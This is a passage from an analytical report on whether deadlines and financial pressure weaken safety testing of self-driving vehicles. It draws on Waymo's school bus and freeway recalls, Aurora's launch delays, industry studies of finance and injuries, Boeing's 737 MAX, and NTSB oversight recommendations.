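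IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for a reliable figure. The researchers had to rely on mileage figures from Waymo that they could not verify, and Waymo drove more than four-fifths of the 271 million miles after their data ended. The institute's president said that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

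*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, January 2026) answered that we don't know. For deaths, that answer is still reasonable. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their test requires that distance to be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to count such crashes because the figures for human drivers include them. A single death raises the distance required to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times while accumulating its miles.

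Injury data provide strong evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on city streets, so the assumption behind RAND's argument for early release holds for them. But a bad software release may not show up in an average over five cities and several years, and the average doesn't count dangerous behaviour that injures nobody.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past such buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off.

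In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated August 20, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

A stopped school bus is neither rare nor hard to stage on a track. Waymo says it compares each version with the last to catch anything that has got worse, but those checks evidently missed this fault. Waymo learned of it from cars already in service, identified the cause in October, and updated the fleet to correct it between November 5 and 17.

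Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, wrote to Waymo on November 20 that it had counted 19 violations since the school year began, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that the update was in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it solved the problem. Waymo refused, according to School Transportation News.

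Waymo's refusal to pause service during school bus hours in Austin resembles Cruise's decision to keep its cars on the road after learning that one had dragged a pedestrian. Those hours include both rush hours, so a pause would have been expensive, though Waymo has never given cost as a reason. Its safety chief said that no incident had involved a collision and that the cars did better around school buses than human drivers do, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

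Some of the five cars may not have received the update yet, but the violations continued long after every car had it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it had found came after November 17, 2025. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the fault had existed for only about two months before the correction, and NHTSA had nearly a year afterwards to find more cases from a growing fleet. NHTSA has not made the total public, so nobody outside can calculate whether the rate fell. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to the website Bot Mutiny (2026).

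At least one later violation had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

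A company that doubles its fleet needs many more remote workers, so investigators might ask how long this one had been in the job and how many cars he or she was handling. Their preliminary report does not address either question. Neither that report nor Waymo's recall report mentions a launch date or a shortened test. The update shows that there was a gap in Waymo's testing, but it does not show that haste caused it.

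### Freeways, floods and emergency scenes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road. Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still working on a permanent solution when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

Problems on freeways cost Waymo more. The company had offered public freeway rides only since November 2025, according to Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In April 2026 cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones six times. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving pending some operational changes. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Service began to return on June 25, according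 to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

So Waymo has people who can withdraw a new product within a day, and they have used that power. Waymo wrote the account itself, but it did so in a legal filing, where a false statement could lead to charges like those Cruise faced.

It is less clear that Waymo waited long enough before restarting. The fault came back within a month of the first restriction. Waymo had stopped its own cars in the spring, but when the fault came back again in November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then issued two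 more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo has not published the tests it relied on when it resumed service in June. It may have hurried to restore a profitable service, or construction zones may be harder to drive through than its engineers thought. Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not cover these roads because it excludes freeways.

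Emergency scenes have been a problem for the whole industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Austin had logged 230 issues with self-driving cars of all makes since 2023, after a self-driving car blocked an ambulance at a shooting. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the excuse that these were rare edge cases and said he would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions. Some news reports wrongly described this as a deadline for fixing the cars.

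Waymo was then giving more than 500,000 rides a week in 11 American markets and preparing to enter four more, according to 94.5 WPTI's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). In October, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, the same number it had announced in 2018.

Koopman has made the most direct argument that this growth is too fast. In an interview quoted in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, he said that companies must fix problems as quickly as they find them, and that with floods and construction zones "they haven't been able to fix them". His argument doesn't depend on companies having cut tests, since a larger fleet runs into more faults even if the testing is as good as before.

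If he is right, slower growth would have meant fewer blocked ambulances and fewer cars in construction zones. But with a smaller fleet, Waymo would also have found the faults later, and its crash figures suggest that more passengers would have been hurt if they had travelled with human drivers instead. NHTSA didn't blame the speed of expansion in its letter. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, included both the warning and a list of rules the agency was loosening to help the industry grow.

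### Injured test drivers

Expansion also means more testing with people in the cars, and some have been hurt. In August 2026 TechCrunch obtained injury records that employers had sent to the federal workplace safety agency, and other outlets followed up in September. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that at least 24 test drivers at Waymo and Amazon's Zoox suffered injuries such as whiplash and sprains in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the safety driver missed 175 days of work. In another case the steering wheel spun and caught the driver's hand.

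Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's safety drivers, reported 11 of the injuries for 2025. In at least two cases the car braked hard for no clear reason, according to *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026). Zoox drivers said their cars braked for debris that wasn't there, and Richman reports that they were still complaining of hard braking in July 2026.

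Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies expanded into new cities, and infers that they are falling behind on the software needed to protect the drivers. The records don't establish that, because if a company's test miles and injuries both double, each mile is as safe as before. Waymo replied that its cars had driven tens of millions of miles with people at the wheel, but neither company gave yearly mileage, so nobody can check whether injuries per mile rose.

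The type of injury, though, suggests that Waymo and Zoox weren't tuning their cars for demonstrations. People inside were hurt because the cars braked too readily, which a company preparing a smooth ride for investors would want to fix. Uber's engineers did suppress hard braking, which spared the occupants false alarms but left Herzberg less protected. Leaving hard braking in is still rough on safety drivers, who deserve better.

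### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora has no rich parent company, so it had more reason than Waymo to hurry. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, founded it with two others in 2017. Aurora bought Uber's self-driving unit and went public in November 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, one of the investor exits that worry Koopman. It told its new shareholders to expect driverless trucks in late 2023.

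Aurora later moved the date to 2024. In October 2024, about two months before the deadline, it moved the date again, to April 2025, saying it needed more time to finish its safety validation. Aurora lost roughly $750 million that year and had almost no revenue, so a four-month delay cost it something like $250 million. It could afford the delay because it had raised about $820 million from investors in 2023 and another $483 million in 2024. If the 2024 share sale had failed, Aurora might have made a different decision with the same test results.

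Aurora's delay is better evidence of restraint than most missed dates, because the company named unfinished validation as the reason and bore a large cost. That reason is still Aurora's own explanation, and although the company has described its safety case in public, outsiders have not seen the results that were missing in October and complete by April.

Aurora's trucks began driving themselves between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, just within the new deadline. They had covered only about 1,200 miles without a driver when Aurora announced the launch. About two weeks later, Aurora put a human observer back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because they contained certain prototype parts.

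Urmson agreed to the request but wrote that Aurora did not consider the observer necessary for safety. He said the observer would not drive and the software would still be responsible for bringing the truck to a safe stop. Critics can reasonably ask why Aurora launched before its supplier was satisfied with the parts. Paccar may have been worried about the parts or about being sued if a truck with its badge crashed. Neither company has published enough detail to tell, and nobody has linked the parts to an accident.

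By October 2025 the trucks had driven 100,000 miles without a human at the controls, far too few to draw many conclusions about serious crashes. Aurora planned at the time to remove the observer again in 2026, using trucks from a different maker, International. It had postponed its launch by well over a year in total, and after the launch it accepted a restriction that made its trucks look less driverless than it had advertised.

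### Why Hyundai's head of self-driving left

Hyundai has held back for longer than Aurora and has achieved less. The South Korean group has spread its self-driving work over several units. Motional, an American company that is about 87% owned by Hyundai, develops robotaxis. 42dot, a software company, and a division for advanced vehicles work on cars for private buyers. Song Chang-hyeon ran both until he resigned in December 2025 after meeting the group's chairman, Chung Euisun.

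There are three explanations for his departure. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor faces autonomous driving dilemma* gives the simplest, that he took responsibility for weak progress. Hyundai had bought 42dot for about 428 billion won in 2022 and invested roughly 2 trillion won more (about $1.4 billion). It had postponed its first Level 3 system, which would let drivers look away from the road in some conditions, for five years in a row. Shortly before he left, Tesla and General Motors had brought hands-off driver assistance to Korea ahead of Hyundai.

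The second explanation is a dispute over sensors, but Hyundai's choice of successor is evidence against it. In March 2025, 42dot announced that it would give up lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and rely on cameras as Tesla does. The Korea Times mentions "unceasing controversies" about the direction of the business. But Song's successor, Minwoo Park, helped Tesla move Autopilot to cameras, according to WardsAuto, which would make Park an odd replacement if Hyundai's leaders had removed Song for choosing cameras.

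The third explanation is internal conflict. Experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai hits a pothole on the road to robotaxis* (2025) blamed the delays largely on units with overlapping jobs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai vice chairman seeks to assure staff* reports that after Song left, the group's vice chairman emailed staff to ask for "a true one-team structure" and told them to ignore rumours. The email hints at friction but doesn't identify the people involved or the subject of the dispute. Slow progress is the best supported of the three explanations, and the other two may have helped cause it.

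Nobody has reported that Song resisted pressure to release something unsafe, or that he put such pressure on others. Hyundai's leaders have talked about caution more than most. Its chief executive, José Muñoz, said that Hyundai "should not bring to market a product that isn't perfect". On the day Song resigned, Chung admitted that the group was somewhat late but said safety mattered much more than the gap in technology.

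Hyundai has held back at least once. It delayed its hands-off feature to let the technology mature, which allowed competitors to launch first in Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Kia Replace Both R&D Chiefs Simultaneously in Bold Move*. Market insiders told Korea JoongAng Daily that the group's talk of safety reflected a reluctance to take risks on uncertain technology. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because a system that works poorly is both dangerous and bad for business, and a carmaker that sells millions of ordinary cars can afford to wait for either reason.

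Changes in leadership may matter more to Hyundai's testers than what Muñoz said. Song and the head of hardware research, Yang Heewon, left within days of each other. The Asia Business Daily reports that observers took this to mean the group considered development too slow. In January 2026 Hyundai appointed Park to speed it up. A tester who wants another six months now has to ask a manager whose predecessor left amid complaints about delay. This is pressure, the first of the four links, though no reports so far say that it has changed a test.

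### Ford, Volkswagen and the end of Argo AI

A parent company can also stop funding a developer that takes too long. In 2016, Ford promised to have a driverless taxi in service by 2021. It invested in Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen joined in 2020. Argo eventually had about 2,000 employees. Ford postponed its target to 2022, and in May of that year Argo began running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin, with its own employees as passengers.

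Argo closed five months later. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and shifted its work to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving cars on a large scale were "a long way off".

Argo had been looking for new investors in those months and may have run the driverless tests partly to impress them. But it never opened a driverless service to the public, no serious crash followed, and no former employee has said publicly that the company skipped tests in order to remove the human driver. When the money ran out, the owners did not order a desperate final launch like the one in Koopman's story. Unlike his imaginary chief executive, they had other businesses to protect.

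Ford's impatience therefore led to the loss of jobs and perhaps of a promising technology, but it did not make any road more dangerous. Its effect on other companies is harder to trace. Managers at Cruise, which was opening in Phoenix and Austin that autumn, could see what happened to a competitor that was slow to earn money.

### How far money and luck explain the difference

Money allowed companies to wait but did not ensure that they would. Waymo could keep a person at the wheel for eleven years because Alphabet paid for it, Aurora relied on share sales to fund its delays, and Argo closed because it could not find new investors. But Cruise was receiving more than $2 billion a year from General Motors when it tried to expand very quickly, and Uber was not short of money either.

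Being ahead probably also helped Waymo hold back, because it had no leader to catch, while Cruise was trying to catch Waymo. That advantage is shrinking now that Tesla has more than a thousand robotaxis. Waymo's faults on freeways and around school buses have all come to light since it began growing quickly.

The companies differ most clearly in whether someone had the power to stop the cars and used it. Waymo's committee withdrew the freeway service twice, and Paccar, which had its own reputation to protect, put a person back in Aurora's trucks. Uber had no safety division when its car killed Herzberg, and Cruise's chief executive overruled people who wanted to keep cars off certain streets. Having a committee like Waymo's does not guarantee caution, since Waymo refused to pause in Austin during bus hours.

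Luck matters most early on. Suppose Uber's testing was ten times as deadly as ordinary driving, with one death every 10 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 3 million miles by March 2018, so its chance of getting that far without killing anyone was

e^(−3/10) ≈ 0.74

A company that tested exactly as Uber did would have had a clean record three times out of four, and might have gained a reputation for efficiency. Waymo's early record could also have been partly luck.

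Luck could not explain Waymo's present record. If its cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes where 58 were expected would be far below one in a billion. Even if the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the chance would be about one in a billion. Luck may still have played a part with rarer faults. Waymo says its cars could still detect pedestrians while driving past school buses, which is probably one reason they hit no children there. But drivers are supposed to stop for the bus so that a child's safety doesn't depend on being seen in time.

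## Other industries: whether financial pressure measurably lowers safety

Economists have used long records from airlines, factories and other businesses to test whether companies become less safe when they are short of money or close to a financial target. Luck and the quality of individual managers affect the results much less when researchers can compare hundreds of companies, and there are too few self-driving developers to do this.

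### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, with its accidents the following year. An accident meant that someone died or suffered a serious injury, or that an aircraft had substantial damage. Airlines averaged only 1.35 accidents a year, so she used a model for counting rare events:

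expected accidents = *D* × e^(*a* + *bM*)

Here *D* is the number of flights, *M* is the previous year's margin, and *a* covers other influences, such as flight length and the technology of the time. Rose estimated *b* at −0.97. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, one standard deviation in her data, was therefore associated with about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42.

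That estimate falls just short of the usual 95% standard of confidence. It could also reflect good management, which might make an airline both profitable and safe. So Rose also compared each airline with its own long-run average, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise. Something else may still have changed along with profits, such as a rapid expansion that used up cash and brought in inexperienced crews. Rose had no figures for what the airlines spent on safety.

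For airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20% fewer accidents. She found no clear effect for the six largest airlines. She suggested that big airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that regulators might watch them more closely. If the first explanation is right, a bad financial year should affect safety less at a developer like Waymo than at a start-up.

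### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. They expected companies short of money to cut safety spending early because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The benefits of a safety test that finds nothing wrong are also slow to arrive and hard to measure.

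Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces rose by 5.6% the next year. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so permanently dangerous factories cannot explain the result. Debt also predicted later injuries but not earlier ones, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. They still warned against treating this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because a company's management or growth could have changed at the same time.

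They therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax cut on profits brought home from abroad | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries with more cash |
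| The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more injuries with less cash |
| Changes in the oil price from 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil | 8.4% fewer injuries with more cash |

The tax cut comparison is the most convincing of the three because injury trends in the two groups were almost the same before the cut. But in one check that matched workplaces within industries, the effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. In the credit freeze comparison, the two groups' trends already differed before the freeze, and the oil comparison covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. Still, unrelated causes are less likely to explain the same pattern in all three comparisons than in any one of them.

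Cohn and Wardlaw also estimated, very roughly, that each injury cost a company about $99,000 in lost value. If so, when companies short of cash saved on safety, their own shareholders later lost money. The cost of accidents therefore seems to restrain companies less when they are short of cash.

In contrast, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule an inspector would check.

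Financial pressure may affect customers as well as workers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Evidence from two sudden, industry-wide falls in cash flow supported this finding. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend on somebody finding the fault and on the company acting. A company short of money might delay a recall, which would hide part of the effect, while a careful company might recall products that another would leave on sale.

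### Targets with a date

A launch date is more like a quarterly profit forecast than a debt, because managers either meet or miss it on a known day, while debt can put pressure on a company for years. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies in the first group are more likely to have strained to meet the forecast.

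Injury rates were 5 to 15% higher when a company only just reached its earnings forecast, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). The sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* puts the annual rates at about one worker in 24 when a company only just reached its forecast and one in 27 otherwise. In a factory of 1,000 people, that is about 42 injuries a year instead of 37.

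Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and maintenance. Both have counterparts in self-driving, such as a safety driver who does two jobs. But companies were not randomly assigned to the group that just met analysts' forecasts. A late rush of orders could bring a company up to its forecast and also tire its workers, even if no manager was trying to meet the forecast.

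Lenders can apply pressure more directly, because they gain power over how a company is run when it breaks a condition of its loan, such as a limit on debt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe. The main doubt is whether the lenders caused the harm, since companies that break loan conditions are usually in trouble already, and that trouble may itself cause injuries.

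Outside scrutiny can also improve safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. The effect was stronger where internal controls were weak. Analysts may simply prefer to follow well-run companies, though the researchers tried to rule this out. Analysts who ask about injuries may make a company safer on average, even if pressure to meet a forecast makes it less safe in a quarter when it is about to miss.

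### Boeing's 737 MAX

None of these researchers could watch managers make decisions, but congressional investigators came closer when they looked into two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, so the documents it quotes are more trustworthy than its characterizations of events.

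Boeing was hurrying to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. In the conference room where the programme's leaders met, managers put up clocks counting down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called them "an excitement generator" but agreed that they were also about the schedule. When the MAX first flew in January 2016, Boeing rewarded the aircraft's chief engineer with stock options.

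The best evidence that commercial goals changed a decision comes from Boeing's rejection of synthetic airspeed for the 737 MAX. This backup system, which the 787 already had, estimates an aircraft's speed from other data when the usual instruments fail. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. In February 2013 a Boeing pilot warned by email that making synthetic airspeed standard on the MAX "would likely jeopardize the Program directive" on training. An engineer later complained that managers had rejected the feature because of cost and training. The committee thought it might have given the pilots in the first crash another clue that a sensor had failed, but the pilots in the second crash diagnosed the problem correctly and still could not save the aircraft.

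Two findings are about testing itself. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot found that a slow response to MCAS could be "catastrophic", but Boeing did not investigate this fully, nor did it tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft. In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it more control over the aircraft, and later acknowledged that it had not repeated several tests after the redesign. Self-driving developers face the same problem whenever they rely on tests of an earlier version of their software. Neither finding gives the schedule as the reason, although the committee believed that the wish to avoid simulator training influenced decisions throughout the programme.

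A whistleblower also gave the committee an internal survey from November 2016. More than 520 people took part, all from the unit where Boeing employees check designs on the FAA's behalf. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had felt it more than once. Their comments mentioned the schedule, heavy workloads and confusion from answering to both Boeing and the FAA. The survey measured how many people felt pressure, but not how many gave in to it.

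Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that Boeing faced competitive pressures every day "but that never, never takes priority over safety". Asked about the survey, he pointed out that 97% of employees knew how to report undue pressure. The chief engineer, John Hamilton, said that Boeing trained managers in how to treat the representatives and that the FAA had audited its follow-up. Leverkuhn said that Boeing reviewed every proposed change in detail and turned some down because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required". Boeing also maintained that it had followed the rules in certifying the aircraft.

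Muilenburg's answer is hard to reconcile with the email about synthetic airspeed, but that email is about training costs, not a deadline. The committee found evidence for each of the four links between pressure and harm, though not all of it concerned the same decision. It also heard from Ed Pierson, a factory manager who warned in June 2018 that the pace of production was exhausting workers. Boeing did not slow production, but the committee found no evidence that the factory problems he described contributed to either crash.

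The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. If the risk of ruin makes companies careful, Boeing should have been among the most careful, because it was rich and had a reputation to lose.

### How much applies to self-driving cars

The statistical studies make it more plausible that a self-driving company would cut back on safety when money is tight. They come from different industries and decades, and most of the estimated effects are between 5 and 15%. But they measure injuries, accidents and recalls, whereas critics of the self-driving industry are concerned with testing before release. Injuries can rise because tired workers make mistakes, even if testing doesn't change.

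Most of the companies in these studies also had an established business. Self-driving developers have mostly lost money since they were founded, so even a well-funded one would look financially constrained compared with an airline. Whether a developer's owner will cover its losses may matter more than the losses themselves, and none of these studies measures that.

Crash records could not reveal an effect of this size in self-driving for a long time. Suppose that deadlines raise the rate of injury crashes by 10%, and that researchers compare equal mileage driven by hurried and unhurried releases. For 95% confidence and a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, the number of injury crashes they need in each group is about

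2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.1)² ≈ 1,700

Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles. At that rate, each group would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles, nine times Waymo's total.

### How to test the claim directly

Researchers would learn more, and sooner, by measuring how well testers catch faults. Engineers outside the test team could plant known faults in copies of the software and count how many the testers catch. One fault might make the car lose track of cyclists in low sun. The copies would run only in simulation and on closed tracks. If testers normally catch 90% of planted faults and catch 80% under a deadline, about 200 faults in each condition would be enough to detect the difference. That could be 20 releases in each condition with ten faults each, or somewhat more, because faults in the same release are not independent.

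The researchers would also need records from inside the companies:

| Records | Use |
|---|---|
| Launch promises, funding conditions, bonuses and remaining cash, all dated | To measure the pressure on each release |
| Every version of the test plan, with the reason for each change | To see whether managers cut tests or lowered targets as the date approached |
| Release decisions, including postponements | To see whether the company moved the date instead |
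| Faults and crashes per mile after release | To see whether missed faults reached the road |

To measure how deadlines affect safety testing, researchers should look for pressure that changed for unrelated reasons, as Cohn and Wardlaw did. For example, a parent company might cut funding after a bad year in another business, or a permit might arrive three months late and give testers unexpected time. The researchers would then compare the change in testing at that company with the change at others over the same months. Comparing hurried releases with unhurried ones would not be enough, because companies choose when to hurry. A company may announce an early date because its software is doing well, which would make deadlines look harmless, or rush because a difficult release is already late, which would make deadlines look worse than they are.

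If deadlines weaken testing, testers should catch fewer planted faults after a funding cut and more when a late permit gives them extra time. If the defenders are right that deadlines don't weaken testing, the catch rate should stay about the same, and companies should postpone launches when a version fails.

Access would be the hardest part. Cohn and Wardlaw could do their study because federal law requires employers to keep injury logs, and the government let researchers use them without identifying individual workplaces. Self-driving companies keep their test plans private, and there are so few of them that readers could easily guess which company each result came from. The companies that volunteered would probably be those most confident in their testing, and testers who knew about the planted faults might search harder than usual. Researchers could reduce that effect by planting faults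 throughout the year, so that testers never knew which releases counted in the study.

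## Whether outside rules and independent sign-off protect testing from deadlines

Some critics worry less about pressure from executives than about who decides that testing is finished. Deadlines are normal in business, and a self-driving company without any might never finish a car. These critics think the mistake is letting a company under pressure judge whether its own cars are ready. They argue that the chief executive's desire to launch by a certain date would matter much less if someone outside the company had to approve each launch.

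Uber's move to Arizona is a good argument for outside rules. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which didn't require a permit. No state or federal rule required Uber to explain how it kept a lone safety driver attentive.

### What the NTSB asked for after Tempe

NTSB investigators told a hearing in November 2019 that federal and state oversight of self-driving vehicle testing was insufficient, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*. NHTSA invited companies to publish safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Many contained little useful safety or technical information, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Some states required a risk management plan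 before they allowed testing, but many did not.

NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations, one of them to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing agencies.

| Number | Sent to | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety report from anyone testing on public roads | NHTSA declined in 2020; still on its list of open recommendations |
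| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the reports, including how companies keep safety drivers attentive | As above |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers | Unclear |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Unclear |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do what the NTSB asked of Arizona | Closed in December 2020 |
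| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish its safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

It is unclear from the NTSB's summary whether the agency closed the last two recommendations because it was satisfied. Uber had sold its self-driving unit more than three years before the NTSB closed H-19-52, so there may have been nothing left to check.

NHTSA (2020) replied that it knew of no consensus among developers about how to judge safety from such reports. It considered voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider the idea once there was more agreement. This was a fair answer about the software, but the NTSB had also asked NHTSA to check whether companies monitored their safety drivers. Even without knowing how to evaluate the software, an official could have asked Uber how often supervisors reviewed the recordings.

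In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB again asked NHTSA to require and evaluate safety information. NHTSA's list of open recommendations also includes H-20-010, from April 2020, about considering school buses when it examines developers' safety reports. Five years after that recommendation, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. A report filed before testing began would not have caught that fault, because a later software update introduced it. But if NHTSA had asked about school buses every year, Waymo would have had another reason to test how its cars responded to them before each release.

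NHTSA came closer to the NTSB's position in January 2025, when it proposed a national programme called AV STEP. The draft included an independent assessment and disclosures about the assessor's credibility, but the programme was voluntary (NHTSA, 2024). The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, complained that it "essentially asks manufacturers to self-regulate" and called for mandatory standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, wanted to limit "unintended consequences for the industry". NHTSA did not mention AV STEP in its July 2026 account of its work since the previous April. Seven years after the NTSB's letters, companies still don't need to show a federal agency a safety plan before they test an ordinary car with self-driving software on public roads.

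### Safeguards inside companies

Without such a rule, the first protection has to come from the company. One option is to give a safety chief the power to stop a launch. If testers find a serious fault a month before the launch, a head of engineering whose bonus depends on the date may be reluctant to delay. A safety chief with no such bonus can refuse to sign off without losing money.

A safety chief's veto over launches is weaker if the chief executive can dismiss the safety chief, or if the testers' reports go through the head of engineering first. A company can also appoint someone who never uses the veto. The best evidence that it works is a list of the launches the safety chief has stopped and anyone who overruled those decisions. Waymo can point to its freeway restrictions as evidence. Cruise gave its safety chief a veto only after its car had dragged a pedestrian.

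UL 4600, the standard for safety cases that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It calls for an assessment by someone independent of the people who wrote the safety case. It also lists many hazards and common mistakes, and companies should justify leaving out any that don't apply. If managers drop the night-time cyclist tests to save two weeks, the safety case contains less evidence that the car is safe around cyclists, and a competent assessor should notice.

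The standard doesn't set a crash rate that the car must achieve, though, and the assessor can be an employee of the company. An outside firm may not be much tougher if the company chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. If the assessment comes after the company has announced the launch and hired the depot staff, an assessor who finds a gap will face much the same pressure as the testers did.

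A safety management system is meant to catch dangerous decisions that have nothing to do with the software. With a working system, Uber would have had to write down the risks of removing the second employee, choose ways to reduce them and later check that those measures worked. The NTSB believes this would have dealt with all the safety problems in Uber's testing. That seems optimistic, since the managers who wanted more cars on the road might also have filled in the forms. They could have rated the risk of an inattentive driver as low and promised to review recordings that nobody would have had time to watch.

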